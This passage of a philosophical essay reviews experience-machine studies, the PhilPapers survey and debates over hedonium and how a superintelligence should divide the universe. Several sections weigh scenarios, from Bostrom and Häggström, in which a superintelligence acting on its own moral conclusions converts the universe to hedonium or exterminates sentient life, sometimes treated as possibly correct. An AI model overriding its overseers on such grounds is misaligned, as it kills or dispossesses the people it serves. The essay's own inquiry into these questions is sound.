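Summaries of this research often give only the prison result. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for example, contrasts the 13% who would leave for prison with the large majority who refuse Nozick's machine, and attributes the difference to status quo bias. But people who value reality highly might still refuse to go to prison for it, and only 24 students answered that question. The Monaco result is better evidence, because half the students stayed when they could have had a comfortable real life.

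De Brigard concluded that people are reluctant to abandon the life they have, whether it is real or simulated. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still defends this explanation and adds that many people find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life. *Experience machine experiments* describes Smith's alternative explanation, that people may want to keep their relationships, which could make it quite rational to stay in the machine.

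Both explanations weaken Nozick's argument, since neither requires people to value reality for its own sake. But neither supports turning everyone into hedonium. Someone who would stay in a simulation to keep her friends, or because it is the only life she knows, has an equally good reason to object if a machine replaces all of it with bliss loops.

### Two choices for Boris

Weijers tried to remove the attraction of the status quo altogether. He asked students to advise a stranger called Boris, who has just found out that he has spent half his life in reality and half in an experience machine, where he had nearly all his most enjoyable experiences. Boris must choose one for the rest of his life, and he will forget having chosen. About 55% of the students thought the machine would be best for him, whereas 16% of those who read Nozick's story would plug in themselves.

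It is hard to say how much of this difference comes from removing the status quo. In an earlier round of the experiment, 48% of students recommended the machine to a stranger who had just been offered a place. When the stranger had already spent half his life in the machine and half outside it, 60% recommended it. Chance could produce a gap of that size about one time in twenty. Many students therefore seem willing to send a stranger into the machine even without that history, perhaps because they don't picture everything he would leave behind.

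Weijers concluded that his version gives no strong evidence for or against hedonism. Other hedonists go further and claim that no widespread intuition against hedonism exists, as Stevenson (2018) describes in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*.

Rowland thinks they have overlooked that people could recommend the machine to Boris while still thinking that reality has some value, because his life there would be much more enjoyable. Suppose people score a life by its pleasure and add a bonus if it is real, and Boris can have 80 units of pleasure in the machine or 50 in reality. Someone whose bonus is 20 will recommend the machine, by 80 to 70, while someone whose bonus is 40 will recommend reality, by 90 to 80. A class could therefore split evenly even if none of its members were hedonists.

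To test this, Rowland changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and put it to 81 people he recruited online. Seventy-three of them, or 90%, said Boris should choose the real life. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had either ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

Rowland gave people only two options, although a consistent hedonist should say that Boris's choice between the two lives makes no difference. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a serious mistake. Rowland replies that he asked everyone to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference. Hedonists who had to pick at random should also have split roughly evenly between the two options. This is a fairly good reply, though people's explanations of their choices are not always reliable.

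A second problem is that Boris loses no pleasure by choosing reality. Even someone who is 99% sure that hedonism is true should advise him to take the real life, in case it has some extra value. So the experiment suggests that most people place some extra value on reality, but it doesn't show how much. The amount matters for hedonium, which would contain far more pleasure than an ordinary life.

### A pill instead of a tank

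Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven tested whether people object to the pleasure or to the device that provides it. In their short version of Nozick's story, 29% of participants accepted the machine. When the researchers offered a pill instead, 53% accepted.

A pill is more familiar than a tank full of electrodes, but it also lets people feel better while staying in touch with the world around them. They can still meet their friends and know what is going on, though their feelings may no longer suit the occasion. So the result suggests that many people don't mind getting pleasure artificially if they can keep the rest of their lives. It doesn't show that they would accept Nozick's machine if it looked less frightening.

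This bears on the steps that lead to Bostrom's bliss loop. The first step, electrodes in the pleasure centres, is more like the pill than the machine. Perhaps half of us would accept a mild version of it, at least if voluntary. But this doesn't mean that half of us would accept the later steps, which take away our friends and the world.

### What philosophers say

Guido Löhr compared philosophers and lay people on several versions of the experience machine. Both groups gave inconsistent answers, and the philosophers were only slightly more consistent, despite having more practice with thought experiments. Among those who preferred reality, 46% of philosophers and 39% of lay people gave reasons that ignored part of the story or added something to it. For example, one philosopher refused to plug in because his girlfriend would be sad.

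The largest survey of philosophers is more useful for finding out what they believe. Bourget and Chalmers, in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, put 100 questions to 1,785 English-speaking philosophers, though not everyone answered all of them. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* gives these figures for the 967 who answered a question about well-being:

| Theory of well-being | Accept or lean towards |
|---|---|
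| Objective list | 53.2% |
| Desire satisfaction | 18.6% |
| Hedonism or experientialism | 12.7% |
| Other | 24.8% |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because people could accept more than one answer. The true share of hedonists is probably below 12.7%, since experientialism includes anyone who thinks well-being consists entirely of experiences. Kraut, for example, could choose that answer even though he rejects the oyster's life.

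Of the 1,642 people who answered a question about the experience machine, 13.3% would enter, 76.9% would not, and the rest gave some other answer. Those who would enter are not necessarily the hedonists, though the percentages for the two groups are similar. Someone who values many things might enter to escape a miserable life, and a hedonistic utilitarian might stay outside to help others. In *Editors' thoughts*, Bourget and Chalmers concede that perhaps they should have asked whether it is rational to enter. They also left people to fill in the details of the machine themselves.

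Philosophers have spent longer thinking about well-being than most people, and in the survey four times as many accept an objective list as accept hedonism or experientialism. This is some evidence that reflection doesn't usually lead to hedonism. However, generations of students have learned from textbooks that the experience machine refutes hedonism, so philosophers' agreement may partly reflect what they were taught. People already hostile to hedonism may also be more or less likely than others to study philosophy, and the survey doesn't show which.

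### How hedonium differs from the machine

No question in these experiments or in the 100-question survey was about a universe of simple blissful minds. We have to infer what people would say about one from their answers about the machine, which differs from hedonium in several ways.

The most obvious difference between Nozick's experience machine and hedonium is that nobody enters hedonium. Nozick asked what would be good for you, and assumed you would still exist to enjoy it. Hedonium gives its pleasure to new minds, and the people it replaces may get nothing. Someone who would happily plug into the machine could therefore be horrified by hedonium. People who would never plug in might still be glad for blissful minds to exist in a distant galaxy that nobody was using.

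A bliss loop made from uploaded people is supposed to be different because the minds in it count as "us", which assumes that people survive uploading. Bourget and Chalmers also asked philosophers about replacing someone's brain with a digital copy. Of the 1,016 who answered, 54% thought this would be death and 27% thought the person would survive. If the majority is right, the people uploaded would not be alive to enjoy the loop.

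The experience machine also provides much more than pleasure. The students who sent Boris into it had read that it offers a varied and unpredictable life, in which people strive for their goals and sometimes feel grief. People in the machine still have stories, surprises and the impression of having friends. Accepting that life is very different from accepting one ecstatic minute repeated forever.

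Hedonium may avoid one objection to the experience machine, which is that it deceives people. People in the machine wrongly believe they have written novels and made friends, but a very simple mind may have no beliefs that could be false. Someone who dislikes the machine mainly because of the deception might not have the same complaint about hedonium, so we can't argue that anyone who rejects the machine must reject hedonium even more strongly.

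Two conclusions hold despite these differences. Many people would give up contact with reality for enough pleasure, but most seem to give at least a little weight to something besides how their lives feel. A typical request for happiness is therefore unlikely to mean "as much pleasure as possible, whatever else we lose". If a machine built hedonium for Anna, none of these studies would be evidence that she wanted it. But they also don't show that she would reject hedonium whatever the trade-off, or that she would object if it filled only the galaxies that people had no plans for.

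Researchers could survey people directly, asking them to choose between a galaxy of ordinary happy lives and a galaxy of simple blissful minds. They could vary how much pleasure the second galaxy contains and whether anyone now alive would lose their life. Many participants would probably doubt that simulated minds feel anything, even if told to assume that they do. Among philosophers, 39% lean towards thinking that some future AI systems will be conscious, and 27% lean against it. The researchers would have to find out whether people who refused hedonium were rejecting pleasure or doubting that it was there.

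### Would more reflection bring agreement?

All these answers come from people who had thought about the question for a few minutes, or at most for an academic career. With better information and much more time, they might change their minds, and perhaps they would all become hedonists. If the standard is informed reflection, the views they would reach then are the ones that matter.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Moorhouse and MacAskill, gives several reasons to doubt that reflection will bring people to agree on any view. They ask whether most people with power would come to hold the correct moral view and also be motivated to act on it. Our present agreement about health, wealth and freedom may not show that our values are similar, because people with very different values all have reason to want things that are useful for almost any goal. A hedonist and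 a desire theorist both want to cure malaria. But if each could design an ideal life, the hedonist's might gradually turn into undifferentiated bliss with hardly any desires in it, and the desire theorist might think that life was getting worse as it changed.

We have also done very little reflecting. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare us to people who have each walked ten metres from the same spot. They are still close together, but after 100 miles in slightly different directions they will be far apart. This is a good reason not to rely on present agreement, but it doesn't show that we will diverge. If all the walkers were heading for the same mountain, they could start a long way apart and still end up together. The comparison assumes that reflection has no such destination, and a hedonist who thinks we can discover the truth will deny that.

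Superintelligent advisers could greatly speed up this reflection and correct factual mistakes, but people would have to take their advice. Someone buying their partner a birthday present might suspect that, after countless years of ethical reflection, they would decide to spend the money on strangers. They would probably buy the present anyway. Moorhouse and MacAskill think most people would likewise regard their reflective selves as alien creatures rather than authorities. An adviser could try to explain the arguments, but people might lack the concepts to follow them, as a Sumerian priest would if someone tried to explain online privacy.

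This is a problem for using informed reflection to test what a specifier wanted. If Clara would become a hedonist after a million years of thought but would be appalled to learn that today, it isn't clear that a machine serves her by building hedonium now.

### Two hedonists with different hedonium

Even if people all became hedonists, they might not want the same future. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine two people who both come to accept classical utilitarianism. They would still have to agree on what pleasure is, which sizes and types of brain produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best. Computers could probably support a vast range of experiences that nobody has ever had, and they would have to choose among them.

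If there are no moral facts, it is hard to see why two hedonists would choose the same experience. They may share many human preferences, but these evolved to help people choose between foods and friends, and offer little guidance about experiences no human could have. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the task to two people picking the same needle out of an astronomical haystack. The hedonists could also diverge in how they reflect, including how much they trust their first intuitions and how far they are willing to follow an argument.

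How much this matters depends on how much each values the other's choice. Suppose Ben's favourite experience is worth 100 units per joule by his own standard, and another hedonist, Ella, builds hedonium out of a different one. If Ben values Ella's choice at 90 units per joule, he loses only a tenth of the possible value when she gets the galaxy. If he values it at 1, he loses 99%. Moorhouse and MacAskill believe that only a narrow range of futures contains most of the value, so they would expect large losses. But two hedonists seem more likely to choose different experiences than to find each other's nearly worthless, since both experiences would be intensely pleasant.

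A tested theory of valence might also let Ben and Ella agree on what to build without agreeing on any moral facts, if they valued the same things. But if Ben cared only about how good an experience felt, and Ella also required the mind to want it to continue, the same measurements could lead them to build different things.

### If there are moral facts

In the 2020 survey, 62% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are moral facts, and 26% accepted or leaned towards anti-realism. If the realists are right, Ben and Ella have a better chance of agreeing, because they could both discover which experience is best.

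However, Moorhouse and MacAskill think most people would probably find the truth very strange, and so be less likely to act on it. Philosophers disagree about whether someone can sincerely believe that an act is right without being motivated to do it. In the survey, 41% leaned towards thinking that moral judgements motivate us by their nature, and 39% leaned the other way. If they do, people who like their lives as they are have a reason to avoid learning the truth, just as some people avoid lectures about how much they should give to charity. Otherwise, they can learn the truth and carry on as before, like people who agree that they should give more but never do.

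If hedonistic utilitarianism is true, people might still not want the hedonium it recommends. Someone might read a proof of the theory, find no mistake, and still ask an AI for a future that includes their friends.

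## What to do with the universe while hedonism may be true

Nobody has written such a proof for hedonistic utilitarianism or any of its rivals, and people may have to choose a superintelligence's final goal before anyone does. In *Choosing the criteria for choosing*, a chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that they shouldn't simply install their favourite theory, because no moral theory has the support of most philosophers, so most philosophers must be wrong.

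Even someone who guessed correctly that hedonism is true would have to get the details right. Bostrom lists eight open questions about it, including whether pains and pleasures can cancel out, whether there are subconscious pleasures, and how to treat a tiny chance of an enormous pleasure. If a programmer had an independent 80% chance of answering each one correctly, the chance of getting all eight right would be 0.8^8, or about 17%.

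### Telling a machine to do what is right

One way around this is to let the machine work out the answers. In what Bostrom calls the moral rightness proposal, programmers give it the goal of doing whatever is morally right and rely on its intelligence to discover what that is. If it concludes that there are no moral facts, it can shut itself down or follow humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". This is Yudkowsky's term for what we would wish if we knew more, thought faster and were more like the people we want to be, as far as our wishes would then agree. Bostrom thinks one advantage of aiming directly at moral rightness is that even our idealised wishes might be odious.

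If hedonistic utilitarianism is true and the machine finds this out, it might convert the accessible universe into hedonium, and we would probably all die.

Hedonium would most clearly be a faithful consequence if people had asked the machine to do what is morally right. It was hard to say whether Clara meant pleasure when she asked for happiness, but people who ask for moral rightness deliberately ask for an answer that may go against their own opinions. Bostrom calls the risk of an unwelcome answer an essential feature of the proposal. Hedonium would be a misreading only if the machine had made a mistake about morality, or if the programmers had given it a bad definition of "morally right".

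He still hesitates, because it may be unwise to ask for moral rightness at all. We would lose not only the rest of our ordinary lives, but also the far longer and richer ones that a friendly superintelligence could have given us. People who foresaw this might never have given the machine its goal. Someone who agrees to binding arbitration may likewise bitterly regret it when they lose, but this doesn't mean the arbitrator misunderstood the case.

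The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström describes a bleaker possibility, that every sentient being suffers more than it enjoys and that we evolved to think we are happier than we are. An empty universe would then have the highest possible total of pleasure minus suffering, zero, and a machine that followed hedonistic utilitarianism would try to exterminate all sentient life.

We might not be able to choose what to do with the universe. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, considers what would make any superintelligence act morally, whatever goal its designers gave it. Moral facts would have to exist, sufficiently intelligent agents would have to be able to discover them, and discovering them would have to compel those agents to act on them. He is sceptical that all three conditions hold. But if they do and hedonistic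 utilitarianism is true, building any superintelligence would doom us. If they don't all hold, we may be able to choose the machine's values, and would have to decide between what is best for humanity and what is best for the universe.

### Asking only for what is permissible

Bostrom also considers a weaker proposal, moral permissibility. The machine would do whatever humanity's extrapolated volition preferred, as long as this was morally permissible. It would shut down if the instruction turned out to be meaningless, if there were no moral facts, or if it had been wrong to build the machine.

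How much freedom this leaves us depends on how demanding morality is. Suppose the machine has a thousand possible plans. If morality forbids only the 400 that violate a few basic constraints, the machine can choose among the other 600 according to our wishes. But if morality always requires the best outcome, there may be only one permissible plan, and our wishes make no difference. Hedonistic utilitarianism always requires the best outcome, so if it is true, the weaker proposal also leads to hedonium.

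Asking the machine to do whatever we have most reason to ask for might not help either. Some philosophers think we always have most reason to do what is morally best. If they are correct, this instruction is equivalent to asking the machine to do what is morally right.

### Keeping the Milky Way

Bostrom suggests a compromise in which the machine converts everything into hedonium except a small preserve, such as the Milky Way. Humans and other animals could flourish there for billions of years, and by his count a hundred billion other galaxies would still be available for pleasure. He is inclined to prefer this to hedonium everywhere. He admits that someone with this preference isn't putting morality first unconditionally, but thinks they could still be giving it great weight.

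Moorhouse and MacAskill use a lower figure of 20 billion galaxies that our civilisation could affect. The preserve's share of these would be

1 / 20,000,000,000 = 5 / 100,000,000,000 = 0.000000005%

If the reachable universe were a century, the Milky Way would be about a sixth of a second.

Häggström objects that the fraction is irrelevant. He imagines Bostrom finishing the machine's program and choosing between hedonium everywhere and hedonium everywhere except the Milky Way. Bostrom's choice affects only the Milky Way, so he can't defend it by pointing to the other galaxies. By sparing it, he might be choosing 10^24 beings who thrive for trillions of years over 10^45 beings who would be even happier for about as long, which means giving up a billion trillion happier beings for each one in the preserve. Häggström thinks this would dwarf every immoral act anyone has committed on Earth. He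 suggests that appealing to fractions may be like excusing a murder because more than seven billion other people are still alive.

If hedonistic utilitarianism is true, as the example assumes, Häggström is right about the size of the loss. The comparison with murder is less fair, because the beings that the preserve displaces, unlike a murder victim, never exist. But hedonistic utilitarians don't think this difference matters, because they count possible and actual pleasure equally when choosing what to create.

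Bostrom and Häggström may also disagree about what it means to give morality great weight. Suppose someone with a trillion dollars keeps $50, about the same fraction as the Milky Way is of the accessible universe, and gives the rest to charity. Most people would call the donor extremely generous. But if the last $50 could have saved a thousand lives, the donor has also turned down an extremely good bargain. Bostrom focuses on how much the donor gives away, while Häggström focuses on what the remaining $50 could have done. Keeping it makes sense if the donor badly wants the first $50 and hardly cares about the next, and Bostrom's preference makes sense in the same way if one galaxy gives humanity nearly everything it wants.

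Häggström shares the preference for a preserve and admits that he might fall for the argument from fractions too. He objects only that the preference is inconsistent with giving morality great weight.

In the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 24* (2015), a reading-group post on Bostrom's book, one reader finds Häggström's objection shocking. The reader thinks it would be inhuman to deny us one galaxy after we had filled the rest with more good than anyone had imagined. The universe may also be infinite, in which case adding a finite amount of pleasure might not change the total. Another reader replies that no finite act would then make any difference, which seems a good reason not to rely on this argument.

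The first reader also suggests that we may be more likely to build the machine correctly if our descendants will let us use some of our galaxy's resources for ourselves. This is a better defence of the preserve, and even a hedonist who gives no special weight to humanity could accept it. Bostrom makes a similar point, that it may be morally better to promote a nearly ideal plan with some chance of success than an ideal one with none. Suppose a plan to build hedonium everywhere has a 50% chance of success. Leaving out the Milky Way reduces the plan's value by 5 parts in 100 billion, so it is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than 2.5 in 100 billion. But a hedonist has this reason to leave us a galaxy only until the machine is so powerful that other people can't stop it.

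### When one side needs only a little

The preserve is attractive because some people would be almost completely satisfied with one galaxy. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes a case where most people want a free, happy and prosperous society, and a minority are utilitarians who want as much well-being as possible. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes all the other galaxies, both groups get a future almost as good as it could be for them.

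Such a deal may be possible even if one group has much less power than the other. A multi-millionaire obsessed with Roman coins can end up owning most of those that show Julius Caesar, despite having a tiny share of the world's wealth, because other collectors would rather have the money. Groups could also trade if one cares more than the other about location. If some people care most about nearby galaxies, and hedonists don't mind where pleasure occurs, the hedonists can take the distant ones.

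In a 2014 posting on HedWeb, Pearce asks whether different kinds of utilitarians could agree on an arrangement like this, with hedonium surrounding the region where existing minds live. Classical utilitarians would presumably insist on the hedonium. Most preference utilitarians might be indifferent to it. So might negative utilitarians, who care about preventing suffering, as long as nobody in either region ever felt worse than neutral.

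His condition about suffering could be hard to meet. One of KatjaGrace's commenters imagines people who value noble struggle and whose struggles cause more suffering than happiness. A negative utilitarian would object to this even in other people's galaxies, so giving everyone their own galaxies wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

### Happiness machines and rich lives

Dividing the universe also fails when both sides always want more. Someone who holds an objective-list theory may think a universe full of the "happiness machines" Moorhouse and MacAskill describe has lost almost everything of value, and a hedonist may think the same of a universe full of rich lives.

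In the earlier example, simulated lives produced one eightieth as much pleasure as bliss loops from the same resources. By that standard, a hedonist would think that filling the universe with rich lives would waste nearly 99% of its potential. The waste could be greater if pleasure can become far more intense than anything we know. Dostoevsky wrote that someone might give ten years of life for a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect him of exaggerating, but they cite a survey in which more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

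There may therefore be no safe option that everyone would consider nearly ideal. The next table shows how much of the best possible value three people would think we had achieved under different divisions of the universe. Ben is a hedonist, Anna is content with one galaxy of human settlement, and Frank believes in an objective list and thinks that every additional galaxy of rich lives is as valuable as the first. The figures are calculated on the assumption that hedonium is worth nothing to Anna or Frank, and that rich lives contain one eightieth as much pleasure as hedonium.

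| What fills the galaxies | Ben | Anna | Frank |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hedonium | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Hedonium, except in the Milky Way | 99.999999995% | 100% | 0.000000005% |
| Half hedonium, half rich lives | about 51% | 100% | 50% |
| All rich lives | about 1% | 100% | 100% |

Ben and Anna can both be almost perfectly happy with the preserve, but Ben and Frank can't find a similar deal, because any galaxy one of them gains is a loss of about the same size for the other.

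They might do better by using the same galaxies for both purposes. Forethought's essay suggests that hedonists and people who value wisdom could create beings who are both very blissful and very wise. If these beings achieved 80% of the best possible value by Ben's standard and by Frank's, both would prefer creating them to splitting the galaxies evenly. But if the beings felt only one eightieth as much pleasure as hedonium, Ben would rather take half the galaxies and fill them with bliss loops.

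Moorhouse and MacAskill think a good combination is unlikely if each side wants a very particular arrangement of matter. People with similar values may have less to gain from trade than people with different ones. Two people who want the universe to worship different gods have little to offer each other, though either could probably make a deal with an environmentalist. Ben might likewise find it easier to compromise with Anna than with Ella, who also wants hedonium everywhere but disagrees with him about which experiences to put in it.

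### The danger of threats

Bargaining could also make the future worse. If Ben cares about suffering, someone who doesn't could threaten to create a galaxy of dolorium, matter optimised for pain, unless Ben hands over some of his galaxies. Ben would then have to either give up resources he could have used for pleasure or risk the suffering he wanted to prevent.

Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that even a few such threats could destroy much of the future's value. Suppose people use 99% of all galaxies for hedonium, and 1% for dolorium because someone carried out a threat. If a galaxy of dolorium contains as much pain as a galaxy of hedonium contains pleasure, the net value is 99 − 1 = 98% of the maximum. But if it contains 100 times as much, the net value is 99 − 100 = −1%, which is worse than an empty universe.

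Threats can do harm even if nobody carries them out. People with good values may be less willing to make threats, and could gradually lose resources to people with worse values. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they haven't investigated this in depth, and that there is little public writing on it, partly because learning about threats can make threats more likely. They recommend trying hard to prevent threats, even if this requires sacrifices. Their argument for trade therefore depends on having some way to enforce bargains while ruling out extortion, and they aren't sure that everyone would agree to such a system or that it would last.

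### When one person is unsure

A person who doesn't know whether hedonism is true has a similar problem. Suppose Clara thinks there is a 40% chance that Ben is right and a 60% chance that Frank is. She gives a share x of the galaxies to hedonium and the rest to rich lives. If she scores the best possible future as 1 on each view and ignores the small amount of pleasure in rich lives, the expected value is

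0.4x + 0.6(1 − x) = 0.6 − 0.2x

Expected value is highest when x is 0, so she should build no hedonium. If she thought Ben's view was 60% likely, she should build only hedonium. Dividing the galaxies 40 to 60 to reflect her uncertainty doesn't maximise expected value in either case.

These results depend on giving the best future the same score on every view, which Moorhouse and MacAskill think is a mistake. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. This might change little for someone who thinks value has an upper limit, but for someone who thinks it has none, the best possible future became over a billion times better. If we kept that future's score at 1, each galaxy would count for less than a billionth as much as before on the view that value is unlimited, and that view would lose nearly all its influence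 over ordinary choices just because more was at stake.

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare several other ways of scoring the views, and find that the choice of method can determine which option ranks highest. For example, a cautious option offers a 90% chance of a wonderful society confined to our solar system, a 5% chance of the best possible future and a 5% chance of extinction. A more ambitious option offers a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a dystopia. Under one method, the ambitious option scores far worse than extinction. Under another, the two options score about equally, and under a third, the ambitious one scores much higher. They don't draw a firm conclusion, but they think that views with no upper limit should probably have more influence when all the options are better than extinction.

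This could decide whether Clara keeps the Milky Way. Suppose she thinks that Ben's and Anna's views are equally likely, and that k times as much is at stake if Ben is right. By keeping the Milky Way, she loses k × 5 / 100,000,000,000 if Ben is right and gains 1 if Anna is right. She should keep it unless k is more than 20 billion.

There is a simple way to reach that threshold, even though it may sound absurdly high. If Clara thinks a galaxy of hedonium would be better on Ben's view than a galaxy of people on Anna's, then 20 billion galaxies of hedonium are more than 20 billion times as important as one galaxy of people. This is Häggström's objection in another form. Hedonium gets everything if we compare the views galaxy by galaxy, but we keep our preserve if we treat the best future on each view as equally important.

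### Waiting before deciding

Perhaps we should put off any choice we can't reverse, and leave the distant galaxies alone until we understand pleasure and morality better. Coherent extrapolated volition includes some of this caution. As Bostrom explains, the machine is supposed to act only on wishes that it can predict with some confidence and that people would broadly share. It should also need less agreement to prevent an outcome than to bring one about. If informed people still disagreed about hedonium, the machine wouldn't build it.

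How much is lost by waiting depends on what matters. Ben would regret all the pleasure that nobody felt in the meantime, and any galaxies that drifted out of reach. Suppose these losses amounted to ten galaxies a year. After a thousand years he would have lost 10,000 galaxies, or one two-millionth of the total. If he thought people had a 50% chance of choosing correctly now, waiting would be worthwhile if it raised that chance by more than one in four million. Frank could reason in the same way. Both should be willing to wait quite a long time, though Häggström could fairly point out that in a thousand years they would give up 10,000 times as much as Bostrom's preserve.

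Anna loses little as long as the Milky Way is still there. But if she also cares about people alive now, she won't want to wait a thousand years for a superintelligence that could extend their lives. She could ask it for better medicine at once and postpone only the settlement of other galaxies.

David, who cares most about preventing suffering, wanted to leave the galaxies empty. Waiting gives him what he wants for as long as it lasts, so he has a reason to keep finding new questions to study. A delay therefore favors him, and the four of them would need to agree in advance on how it could end.

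Someone also has to enforce the wait. Moorhouse and MacAskill think rapid AI-driven industrial growth could make settling other star systems possible within years or decades. If galaxies belong to whoever reaches them first, people who wait to reflect will lose them to people who don't. To prevent this, some government or machine would need the power to stop everyone else from leaving, and it could later use that power to impose its own answer. Forethought's essay lists concentration of power as an obstacle to good bargains, because a small group is less likely to include anyone who holds the correct moral view.

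Waiting could also make a compromise harder to reach. People who are not yet rich might accept a deal that gives them a comfortable life and leaves most of the universe to others. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that once people have everything money can easily buy, they may want more galaxies without limit. Anna may then start to bargain like Frank. So it might be better to agree on shares early and decide later what to build with them, but anyone who didn't take part in the early agreement would have to live with it.

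An agreement made now about how to use the universe would leave out minds that don't exist yet, which could be most of the minds that ever exist. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* uses the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. Creating such beings could make the world better from an impartial point of view, but common moral norms would then require much more of the rest of us. An agreement made before super-beneficiaries existed would protect us from those requirements, and the super-beneficiaries might reasonably think the agreement unfair.

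Bostrom suggests that one could start with the extrapolated wishes of adults alive when the machine is created, and use those wishes to decide whether to include anyone else. He worries that some of these people might block protection for animals or digital minds, and that the result could be "morally rotten". But if digital minds had full voting rights, they could multiply until they outvoted humans on everything. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, a draft about norms that other civilisations or powerful beings might share, Bostrom (2024) cautions that insisting on our own norms at all costs may be objectionable and unwise.

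A procedure based on informed wishes might still win broad support. Bostrom imagines a member of the Taliban and a Swedish humanist who both accept it, because each expects everyone to agree with them after enough study. Ben and Frank could accept it for the same reason. But almost nobody today shares Ben's view, and the minds with the most to gain from hedonium don't exist yet, so they can't vote.
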